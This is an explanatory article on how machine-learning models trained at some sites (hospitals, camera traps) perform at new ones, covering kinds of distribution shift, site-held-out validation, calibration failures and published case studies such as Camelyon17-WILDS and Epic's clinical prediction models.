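# Testing and adapting AI models at new deployment sites

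## Sites, distribution shifts and the data available at deployment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It arises whenever people train a model in some places and use it in others. A site is any place or installation that produces its own data, such as a hospital, a farm or a wildlife camera. The model learns from labelled examples from the source sites, and the target site is the new one where someone wants to use it. In-distribution performance is how well the model does on new data from the source sites, and out-of-distribution performance is how well it does on data from sites absent from training. A developer who has measured only in-distribution performance may know little about how well the model will do at other sites.

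Camelyon17-WILDS is a dataset for testing how well a tumour classifier trained at three hospitals works at another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of lymph-node tissue from a breast cancer patient, and the label records whether the central 32-by-32 square contains any tumour. Three Dutch hospitals supply 302,436 training patches, cut from thirty slides. The benchmark holds back two more hospitals, one for choosing between models and one for the final test. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

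### What differs from one site to another

Much of the difference between sites is in equipment and protocol. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how these differences affect histology slides. Technicians freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin, and each method leaves different artefacts. The colour of the stained tissue depends on the stain's formulation and how long technicians leave it on. The scanners that digitise the slides also differ in calibration and resolution.

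Patients also differ between sites. Howard and colleagues compared the institutions that sent breast cancer slides to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, and found significant differences in every demographic variable they checked, as well as in hormone-receptor status and TP53 gene mutations. Disease severity can also vary. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model built on hospital admissions and then used in primary care, where patients tend to be earlier in the course of a disease. Prevalence, the share of cases at a site that belong to the class of interest, usually changes with the mix of patients.

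The rules for assigning labels can also change, which is easy to overlook because the image doesn't show them. When the clinical definition of sepsis changed from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so a patient with the same chart could change class. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to reproduce that way of drawing them rather than the true anatomy. The labels in the running example come from such outlines.

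Images from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, also differ between sites. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona studied twenty camera locations in the American Southwest. Some cameras used infrared at night and others used a white flash. Although all twenty locations were in one region with broadly the same animals, each had its own mix of species.

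### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. For statistical purposes a site is then a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of drawing each input together with each label. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given image shows tumour. P(y) is the frequency of each class, and P(x | y) is how appearances vary within a class. The standard kinds of shift occur when one factor in a pair changes and the other stays fixed.

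**Covariate shift** changes P(x) but not P(y | x). Suppose the fourth hospital stains nearly all its slides as darkly as the darkest few at the source hospitals. Dark patches become common, but a pathologist would give any particular patch the same label as before. Similarly, a camera on a trail that animals use mainly after dark takes a larger share of its frames at night, but the correct label for a night frame of a coyote is still "coyote".

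**Label shift** changes P(y) but not P(x | y). If the fourth hospital examines many low-risk patients, tumour tissue is rarer there but looks the same. An ecologist who moves a camera a few kilometres within one habitat might photograph far more coyotes and fewer bobcats, though each species looks the same as before.

Label shift changes the correct probability of tumour for a given image. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the image shows tumour are proportional to the overall odds of tumour at the site. Camelyon17-WILDS contains equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so the odds there are 1 to 1. Suppose a model trained on it correctly assigns a patch an 80% probability of tumour, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of patches at the fourth hospital contain tumour, the site's odds are 1 to 19, so the correct odds for that patch become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

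**Concept shift** changes P(y | x), the probability of a label given the same input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds the condition that P(x) stays fixed, which excludes the change in P(y | x) that label shift causes. Its example is a classifier that sorts news into local and world, where the same articles need different labels when the newspaper is in another city. In the running example, the source labels count a patch as tumour if a single pixel in the central square is tumour. A fourth hospital that required tumour to fill half the square would label many identical patches as non-tumour. For camera traps, Koh and colleagues report that some ecologists give every frame in a burst the same species label, including frames the animal has already left, while others label frame by frame. In their dataset, this inconsistency affects the source and target cameras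 equally. It would become a concept shift if the source sites followed one convention and the target site the other.

The categories can overlap. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists a change of scanner under covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues put a change of imaging equipment in a fourth category, where P(y) stays the same and P(x | y) changes. Both classifications can be correct for the same scanner, provided every image from either machine has one correct label. A more serious problem arises when the target site produces images unlike any from the source sites. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measure of change in P(y | x) is then ill-defined, because those images have no source value for comparison.

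Moving a model to a new site usually causes several kinds of shift at once. Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts more common than not in healthcare. Similarly, moving a camera to a new place changes the background, light, vegetation and species counts. Camelyon17-WILDS has no label shift because its creators balanced the classes at every hospital, whereas at a real new hospital, malignant patches would not make up half the data.

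The mixture of shifts matters because different shifts need different remedies. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target's. It barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors and the same patient yields different numbers. The fix is to recalibrate the measurements. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that a change in the character of the images can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, but the light corrections that work for prevalence assume that nothing else has shifted. Unlabelled data cannot in general show which kind of shift has occurred. Zhao (2026), in *From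 Approximation to Emergence*, treats the names of shifts as diagnostic language that guarantees nothing, which seems right. Anyone who calls a change "covariate shift" is assuming that P(y | x) has stayed the same, and should have a reason for assuming so.

### Measures of performance

A shift can damage one measure of performance and leave another untouched, so the choice of measure decides what a test can detect.

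- Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model labels correctly.
- Sensitivity is the share of true tumour patches that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of tumour-free patches that the model leaves unflagged.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.
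- Macro F1 takes, for each class, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right) and sensitivity, and then averages over classes with equal weight.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the patches given an 80% probability of tumour, about 80% should contain one.

Under pure label shift, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, because each depends only on how patches look within each class. The share of flagged patches that contain tumour can change greatly, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy would hardly notice. For example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an accuracy of 85% at a prevalence of 50%, and 82% of the patches it flags contain tumour. At a prevalence of 5%, its accuracy is still about 80%, but only 19% of flagged patches contain tumour.

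Calibration can also fail without any change in prevalence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which researchers digitised the same slides on different scanners. AUROC stayed largely stable, but calibration shifted with the scanner. Any clinic that acts when the predicted probability exceeds a fixed threshold would then treat some patients differently because of the scanner used.

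In the camera-trap dataset that Koh and colleagues use, about 35% of the images are empty and a few common species make up much of the rest. A model can therefore have high accuracy while missing the rare animals that conservationists most want to count, so Koh and colleagues rank models by macro F1.

### How a model comes to depend on the site

Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the labelled source data. It therefore rewards using any feature that lowers this error, even one unrelated to tumours. Zhao gives a toy model with two features. The core feature determines the label at every site. The spurious feature agrees with the label with probability p, which depends on the site. A rule that uses only the spurious feature has accuracy p, so it is 95% accurate where p is 0.95 and 10% accurate at a site where the association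 has flipped and p is 0.1. If the spurious feature is easier to learn, ERM may well produce a model that relies on it. If p is the same at all the source sites, the source data give no sign that it can vary.

A model can learn to rely on stain colour instead of tissue. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, describe the simplest way this can happen: one institution contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. If 90% of cases were malignant at one institution and 10% at the other, a model that identified the institution from its stain and ignored the tissue would be right 90% of the time. In the running example, each hospital contributes as many tumour patches as normal ones, so identifying the hospital does not help a model predict the label. However, a boundary between tumour and normal that depends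 partly on colour may still fit the stains of three hospitals and be wrong for a fourth.

Networks can learn to recognise which site a slide came from. Howard and colleagues trained one to identify the institution that had submitted a TCGA slide, and it reached an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, which suggests that the signal comes mostly from slide preparation and scanning. Normalising the colours lowered the image-based AUROCs, but they stayed above 0.85.

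That experiment trained the network to identify the site, so it doesn't show that a tumour model would do the same. *Biased data, biased AI* tested this more directly by comparing two networks of the same structure, one trained on images of everyday objects and the other on TCGA slides with cancer type as the only target. Features from the everyday-object network identified the source institution with 70% accuracy, and features from the cancer network did so with more than 86%.

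Foundation models, large models pre-trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, still have this problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them by labelling each tissue patch according to its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. When the label was wrong, they measured how many of the misleading neighbours came from the same medical centre as the patch. With five centres, 20% would do so by chance. For one model, Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

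Grisi and colleagues later examined twenty pathology models on the Camelyon slides. For every model, a simple nearest-neighbour test identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 0.91 to 1.00, about as well as it distinguished tumour from normal tissue. The models differed, however, in whether the hospital or the tissue type was the stronger signal. The share of patches lying at least as close to different tissue from the same hospital as to matching tissue from another ranged from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst. Being able to identify the hospital is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model will fail at a new site.

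A site's signature is easy to see in camera trap pictures. The camera never moves, so all its pictures share the same background, and the animals that frequent the spot appear repeatedly. Koh and colleagues think this likely encourages models to associate particular species with particular locations. Beery and colleagues illustrate this kind of association with a commercial image tagger that recognised cows in a pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach.

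Developers don't notice this on source data because they usually test on a part of it that they set aside at random. That part comes from the same hospitals, with the same stains and the same association between stain and diagnosis, so the shortcut works as well on the test slides as it did in training. Howard and colleagues found that performance estimates were too optimistic when the same institutions appeared in both the training and test data. The camera-trap models of Beery and colleagues did very well at familiar locations and poorly at new ones.

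### What a deployer holds

The fourth hospital starts with a trained model. It may also have the labelled source data, though privacy law often stops hospitals from sharing records. It has plenty of unlabelled target data, which are inputs collected at its own site without the correct answers, and its scanner produces more every day. Labels are scarcer because each one takes a pathologist's time. The full Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides from the five hospitals, but only 50 have tumour outlines. Ecologists face the same shortage. In the projects that Beery and colleagues drew on, biologists fetch the memory cards once a month and experts then sort the pictures by hand, which limits how much data anyone can use.

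Zvuloni, Celi and Behar (2023), in *Generalization in medical AI*, classify approaches to new sites by the data available. With several labelled datasets from past studies, a developer can train on some and test on others before any deployment. With unlabelled data from the new hospital, the developer can also adapt the model to that hospital, which is called unsupervised adaptation. With local labels, the hospital can validate and update the model on its own patients, and keep doing so as practice changes. They consider the second situation the usual one, because a hospital can be expected to collect data continuously but not to label it consistently.

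A deployer can also learn about a site from its staff. Castro and colleagues list details worth comparing between development and deployment: how each site selected its patients, which device and protocol it used, and who annotated the images and under what policy. By phoning the laboratory, a deployer can learn that the fourth hospital changed its scanner last spring, or that its pathologists count isolated tumour cells differently. The deployer could not discover the difference in counting from unlabelled slides, however many were available.

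## Measuring performance on sites held out of training

A developer can find out how a model performs at an unfamiliar site by keeping all of one site's data out of training, then testing the model on that site. Medical researchers call this external validation. The fourth hospital in the running example has no labels yet, so the developer can't run the test there, but can hold out one of the hospitals that do have labels. The result applies to the fourth hospital only if that hospital differs from the source hospitals in roughly the ways they differ from one another.

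### Splitting by site

Splitting images at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Patches cut from one slide share a patient and a stain, and a camera trap takes its frames about a second apart. Splitting by patient removes the near-copies but leaves each hospital's stain and scanner in both sets, so only a split by site can show that a model relies on them.

With several labelled sites, the usual procedure is leave-one-site-out testing:

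1. Set aside one site with all its data.
2. Choose the model's settings using only the remaining sites, holding out a second site to compare them.
3. Train on all the remaining sites with the chosen settings.
4. Test once on the site set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat for every site, and report each score with its number of cases.

*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift in Sepsis* (2026) follows this scheme to predict death from gene activity in four groups of sepsis patients. The researchers trained each model on three groups and tested it on the fourth, which they also kept out of every preparatory step that learns from data, such as scaling the measurements and picking the genes. Developers easily overlook leaks of held-out data into these steps. For example, if they fill in missing blood values using averages over all hospitals,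 data from the held-out hospital has already influenced the model. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), which rotates through five hospitals in the same way, avoids this leak by fitting the procedure for missing values on the development hospitals alone.

Step 2 is needed because tuning on a test site makes the score there too optimistic. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one that scores best at the held-out hospital has fitted the model to that hospital, if only slightly. Camelyon17-WILDS avoids this by having a separate validation hospital, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) used to choose all their settings in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. The sepsis researchers had no spare group for validation. As a check on one of their models, they trained on two of the three available groups and scored on the third,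 rotating which group was held out. They compared eleven strengths of regularisation (a penalty on complicated models) this way before using the fourth group.

Tuning on new data from the source sites would be simpler, but it can favour a different model. Beery and colleagues tracked performance on two validation sets during training, one from familiar camera locations and one from an unfamiliar location. From each run they saved two models, one they expected to do best at familiar locations and one at new locations.

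The average over held-out sites can hide a site where the model is useless. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) describes a leave-one-out test over eight Alzheimer's research centres. For one of the model's outputs, the starting point of each patient's decline, the average R² was 0.317. R² is the share of variation between patients that the predictions account for. It ranged from 0.034 to 0.620 across centres, so this output was close to worthless at the worst one. A small site can also score badly by luck, so the worst result should be reported with care. The test required at least 20 patients per centre, which is still very few, and a confidence interval for each site would help readers tell bad luck from a real failure.

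The choice of held-out sites also affects what the test measures. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) predicted the length of intensive-care stays and ranked 206 hospitals by how far their average stay was from the overall average. The 20 most unusual hospitals became the test set, and the next 10 supplied the training data. The paper describes this as a deliberately hard test and warns against treating the result as an estimate of average performance across hospitals. The same caution applies to Camelyon17-WILDS, whose test hospital has the most distinctive-looking images of the five. Testing on randomly drawn sites would estimate performance at a typical new site, provided the pool resembles the places where people will use the model.

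Leave-one-site-out testing produces as many models as there are sites. Developers usually then train a final model on data from all the sites and release it. The held-out scores evaluate the training procedure, but nobody has tested the released model itself at an unfamiliar site.

### Why the number of sites limits the conclusion

Suppose a model's true performance at site s is μ + b, where μ is the average over all sites and b is that site's own deviation, with variance τ² between sites. A test on n cases adds sampling noise with variance σ²/n. If the developer tests at S sites, the variance of the average score is

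τ²/S + σ²/(S·n)

Collecting more cases at the same sites shrinks only the second term. With a million patches from one hospital, the second term is nearly zero, but the first is still τ².

The first term can be large. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a sepsis model that the health-records company Epic supplies to US hospitals. Nine hospitals in one network tested it on more than 800,000 admissions. Their AUROCs range from 0.54 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, although the sampling noise at each hospital is at most about 0.015 either way. If the nine were a random sample from a roughly normal population of hospitals, a 95% prediction interval for a tenth would run from about 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.82, which is good. Doubling the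 admissions at the same nine hospitals would leave that interval almost unchanged. The interval may be too narrow for a hospital outside the network, which probably differs from the nine more than they differ from each other.

When few sites have been tested, performance at the worst one is a weak guarantee for the next site. If the tested sites and the next one are interchangeable, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next site is worse than all S tested ones is 1/(S + 1). That chance is one in two after one site and one in ten after nine.

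Camelyon17-WILDS has only one test hospital, so its test score doesn't show how much performance varies between new hospitals. The score also depends on the random seed used in training, which sets such things as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the standard training with different seeds, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, compared with 1.9 points on new data from the source hospitals. Two teams using the same code and the same patches with different seeds could easily report accuracies of 64% and 78%.

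A likely reason is that the source data don't determine how the model should treat stains it has never seen. Many slightly different networks fit the three source hospitals about equally well but make different predictions for the fifth. On Camelyon17, a gap of a few points between two training methods, with one run each, is therefore not evidence that either is better. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from seeds to about 2.3 points, which gives a fairly precise estimate, but only for one hospital in the Netherlands.

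### A harder site or an unfit model

A model may score low at a new site because it is unfit for the site, or because the task is harder there and any model would do worse. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the target farms grow denser wheat than the source farms, a detector will score lower on the target farms even if its developers trained it on labels from those farms.

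The usual comparison, between the model's score on fresh source data and its score at the target, mixes the two effects. They come apart with one more measurement, the score at the target of a model trained on labels like the target's:

total drop = (source model at source − target-trained model at target) + (target-trained model at target − source model at target)

The first bracket measures how much harder the target site is. The second compares two models on the same test data, so it measures how much performance the source model loses because it was trained at a different site.

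The numbers in this worked example come from *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the same kind of model separately at three Dutch hospitals to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it, then tested each model at all three. The model from OLVG, a teaching hospital in Amsterdam, had an AUROC of 74.0 out of 100 there and 70.5 at each of the other two hospitals. Judging by these figures alone, the model appears to perform equally worse at both.

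| Test hospital | OLVG model at home | Local model at test hospital | OLVG model at test hospital | Drop from difficulty | Drop from poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad, Rotterdam | 74.0 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 74.0 | 76.5 | 70.5 | −2.5 | 6.0 |

Patients at Maasstad are harder to predict than those at OLVG, but a local model barely beats the one imported from OLVG, so adapting the imported model would bring almost no improvement. Patients at Amsterdam UMC are easier to predict than those at OLVG, yet a local model scores 6 points higher than the imported one.

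The OLVG model's result at Amsterdam seems to come partly from how it ranks cardiac surgery patients against other patients. It trails the local model by only 1.8 points among cardiac surgery patients and 2.1 among everyone else, but the overall AUROC also compares patients across the two groups. At Amsterdam UMC, 2.2% of cardiac patients return or die, against 9.2% of the others, while the OLVG model predicts average risks of 8.5% and 11.3%. It probably ranks many low-risk cardiac patients above riskier patients from other specialties.

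The comparison depends on how good the target-trained model is. Maasstad contributed about 10,000 patients and OLVG about 19,000, so the Maasstad model may have had too little data to perform as well as possible there, which would make the site look harder than it is. Koh and colleagues point out that a fair comparison needs a target-trained model with as much data as the source model had, and that few target sites can supply it. They therefore prefer, where possible, to replace some of the source training data with target data, train on the mixture, and test on the rest of the target data. This can understate the loss, because a model that has to fit both sites may do a little worse at the target than one trained only on target data. Training on the mixture also checks that one model can fit both sites.

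The extra model is less necessary when there are many sites and the held-out ones are chosen at random. Koh and colleagues accept the simple comparison for their camera-trap data because splitting hundreds of cameras at random should produce groups that are about equally difficult on average, which nobody can assume about a single hospital.

### Ranking can survive a move while calibration fails

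AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it doesn't change when all the scores rise but keep their order. Suppose a model at a new hospital predicts double the true odds for every patient. A patient whose true risk is 5% (odds of 1 to 19) gets a prediction of 9.5%, and one whose true risk is 20% gets 33%. The second patient still ranks above the first, so the AUROC is the same as it would be with correct predictions, even though every predicted probability is too high.

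At Maasstad, the OLVG model ranked patients about as well as the local model did, but it predicted that 9.5% would return or die, and 7.1% did. Doctors who used a fixed risk threshold to decide whom to keep in intensive care would have kept too many patients. At Amsterdam UMC, the average prediction was 10.0%, but the actual rate was 5.9%. A single correction for the whole hospital could not have fixed this, because the model overestimated risk almost fourfold for cardiac patients and by about a quarter for other patients.

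Alert systems turn a score into an alarm at a fixed threshold, so poor calibration can cause false alarms or missed cases. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, developed several models at one Korean hospital and tested them at a second Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV, a public database of US intensive-care records. The AUROC of one model, a transformer network that predicts 48 hours ahead, barely fell, from 0.907 at the development hospital to 0.900 on MIMIC-IV. With the alarm threshold from the development hospital, however, specificity fell from 81% to 68%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 36.5% to 13.6%.

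Two shifts lowered that last figure. Kidney injury was rarer in the US data (4.9% of patients) than in the Korean data (11.4%). If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Korean values, the lower prevalence would have cut the share of alarms that were correct to about 19%. The rest of the drop came from the model's scores, which were higher for US patients both with and without kidney injury. The higher scores also raised sensitivity from 84% to 98.5%, so a reader who saw only the AUROC and the sensitivity would have thought the model transferred well.

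The same threshold can also perform differently because patients differ. Patel and colleagues compare two studies of an Epic model that predicts death within a year, both using a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70%. Among people over 65 in the south-eastern United States, sensitivity was 23% and specificity 98%. A hospital that adopted the threshold based on either study would have had little idea how it would perform on its own patients. So for each site and any large patient group, a held-out test should report the average predicted risk beside the observed rate, and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold staff would use in practice.

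### Early results from camera traps and tissue slides

The 2018 camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues was among the first to cleanly compare performance at old and new sites. They drew nine of their twenty locations at random for testing and one for validation, and trained on the other ten. At those ten familiar locations, they trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested on pictures from odd-numbered days. Splitting the pictures at a single date would have mixed in seasonal changes in vegetation and animals.

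With empty frames removed, the classifier got the species wrong in 19.06% of pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of pictures from new ones. The background was an obvious possible cause, so the researchers repeated the experiment on pictures cropped to the animal. Errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Taking the most confident prediction from each burst of frames narrowed the gap only somewhat. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of locations, so label shift is unlikely to explain the gap. Cropped pictures still show the site's lighting, camera angle and some of its surroundings, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these.

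WILDS extended this sort of test to other fields. Sagawa and colleagues give the results for standard training without augmentation, the artificial changes to images that later recovered part of the Camelyon17 loss:

| Dataset | Measure | Source sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Macro F1 | 46.7 | 30.6 |

The camera-trap figure is the more reliable of the two, because it varied by only about one point between seeds and the test covers many cameras. It is also discouraging, because the model was trained on images from more than 200 cameras and still lost about a third of its score at new ones. The 15-point loss on Camelyon17 is better known, but it comes from one unusual hospital and varies between seeds, as described above. Comparing source and target scores directly also doesn't show how much of that loss comes from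 harder slides.

Neither figure shows how often models fail at new sites, because Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. They looked at real shifts in several other areas, including medicine, education and policing, and left out datasets where standard models lost little. Someone who knows the subject only through WILDS will overestimate the typical drop.

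### Epic's clinical models

Since then, researchers have tested many models that hospitals use. Epic's are the most important because the company has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic records. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to customers either as they are or after further training on the customer's own records.

Patel and colleagues collected the independent tests published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the AUROCs for each model that had at least two studies.

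| Epic model | AUROC according to Epic | Pooled AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis figure comes from three studies, including the study of nine hospitals. Its 95% interval, 0.61 to 0.70, describes the average hospital, not the range an individual hospital should expect. Four of the nine hospitals fall above or below it, not counting those at its edge. For all five models, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling noise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites other tests of the first sepsis model with an even wider spread, from 0.47 (slightly worse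 than chance) to 0.83.

It is harder to establish how much of this is due to the models. None of the pooled figures comes with a result for a model trained on the test hospital's own data, so the comparison can't show whether the patients' outcomes were harder to predict or the model was poorly suited to the hospital. For death within a year, two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, who are difficult to rank by risk because they are all seriously ill. The third covered older people generally and found 0.82, much closer to Epic's figure. On the other hand, Patel and colleagues note that hospitals may be less likely to publish bad results, which would make the pooled figures too high.

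Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that hospitals can now adjust the current sepsis model to their own data. A spokesperson pointed to an independent test of that model and said the advice to validate locally agrees with Epic's own guidance.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that test. Both versions of the model were run on the same patients, across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. So Epic is right that the pooled 0.65 is a poor guide to its current product. That figure is still relevant to hospitals in the more than 100 organisations that,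 according to Epic, were using the first version in August 2025.

However, this doesn't show that the new model works at sites held out of its training, because all four health systems had first fine-tuned it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge the version without fine-tuning. Epic had also replaced the algorithm, from a type of logistic regression to a large set of decision trees, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from local training. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local training. A hospital can label that many for sepsis, because a computer can work out the labels from recorded cultures, antibiotics and organ function, but this would be impractical for tumour outlines that a pathologist has to draw.

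Large differences between the four systems also remained after local training. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold in Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of cases. AUROC was lowest at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often begins during the stay. Each site had its own tuned version, so sepsis is probably harder to predict at those two. Even with the better model, staff would have to review 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

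### Other recent tests at hospitals

Losses in radiology look smaller on average. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that tested a model both at its original site and elsewhere, and found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. Only six studies met the review's criteria, so the median is weak evidence. The paper also cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, of which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more. In the most striking of the six studies, a neck-fracture detector was tested on a group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. The test had only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

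Privacy rules are one reason tests usually cover few hospitals, but researchers can send the model to the data instead. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did this, the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge. It tested programs that outline brain tumours on scans at 32 institutions, which kept their own images. The programs generalised well on average but failed in particular cases, which a test at two or three hospitals could easily have missed.

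The kidney-injury study shows that a model's rank at the development hospital can be a poor guide to its rank elsewhere. Of the models that Lee and colleagues compared, a convolutional network had the best AUROC at the development hospital, 0.961 at the moment of onset. Its AUROC fell to 0.818 at the second Korean hospital, below that of a much simpler decision-tree method, but was 0.963 on the US data. The transformer scored lower at the development hospital (0.924), then 0.912 at the second Korean hospital and 0.962 on the US data. A developer who had tested only on the US data would have picked the convolutional network. The decision-tree method held up at the second Korean hospital (0.824) but dropped to 0.686 on the US data, so neither hospital was harder for every model.

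Lee and colleagues' patient selection may have inflated the US results. They required at least 72 hours of records before the injury for patients who developed one, but only 12 hours for the others. The median US stay was 1.6 days, so a network could have identified many cases from the length of the record alone, unless the inputs hid it.

Some models lose all their predictive value at new sites. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes one that predicts blood pressure from hospital records. Its R² for systolic pressure was about 0.24 in the development database and −0.024 in records from other hospitals, which is slightly worse than predicting the average for everybody. The researchers suspected that imputed values caused the drop, since the other hospitals did not record everything the model expected. They rebuilt the model using only measurements that both databases record and define identically,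 but it did even worse at the other hospitals, with an R² of −0.115 compared with 0.214 in the development database. The relationship between the inputs and blood pressure seems to have differed between the hospitals, though even in the development database the shared measurements accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

### When little is lost

Some models lose little performance at a new site. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, trained a model at each of two large Boston hospitals and tested it at the other. The AUROC was 0.927 in one direction and 0.968 in the other. A model trained and tested on data from both hospitals also reached 0.968, so there was no visible loss in the better direction of transfer.

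The task largely explains this. The label records whether the writer of a clinical note affirmed that the patient has heart failure, and the model reads that note. Its strongest features are the phrase "congestive heart failure" and its abbreviation, and it gives negative weights to phrases about a parent's illness. Those words mean the same thing at any hospital, so P(y | x) could not change much. The same team of annotators also labelled the notes from both hospitals under one written procedure, which removed differences that might have arisen if each hospital had labelled its own. When the researchers gave the model only billing codes, its AUROC within the combined data was 0.646, so nearly all of the model's predictive power came from the notes.

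The kidney-injury results fit this explanation. At the moment of onset, when the record contains the whole build-up to the diagnosis, the transformer performed almost as well at both outside hospitals as at the training hospital. For predictions 72 hours ahead, its score fell from 0.901 at the training hospital to 0.776 and 0.713 at the outside hospitals. A forecast has to rely on indirect signs such as age, treatment and general condition, whose connection with the outcome depends more on the hospital.

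Whether a model generalises can also depend on which output is tested. The Alzheimer's model that predicted the starting point of decline so unevenly across centres predicted survival consistently, although both outputs came from the same project and the same patients. Its C-index for survival, a version of AUROC for the timing of events, stayed between 0.904 and 0.968 at all eight centres. The model reached 0.904 at the largest centre even after training without that centre's patients, who made up 41% of the total. Part of the contrast may come from the measures, because the C-index measures only whether the predicted order is right, whereas R² also falls when predictions are too high or too low across a whole centre.

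There is little evidence here that training on more hospitals, the usual suggested remedy, improves performance at new sites. Suleman and colleagues saw smaller losses in studies with several training centres, but those studies differed in many other ways. When Dam and colleagues pooled the data from OLVG and Maasstad, the AUROC at Amsterdam UMC rose only from 70.5 to 71.1, compared with 76.5 for the local model. Two hospitals may be too few, and one of them performs no cardiac surgery, so its data included none of the patients who accounted for most of the problem.

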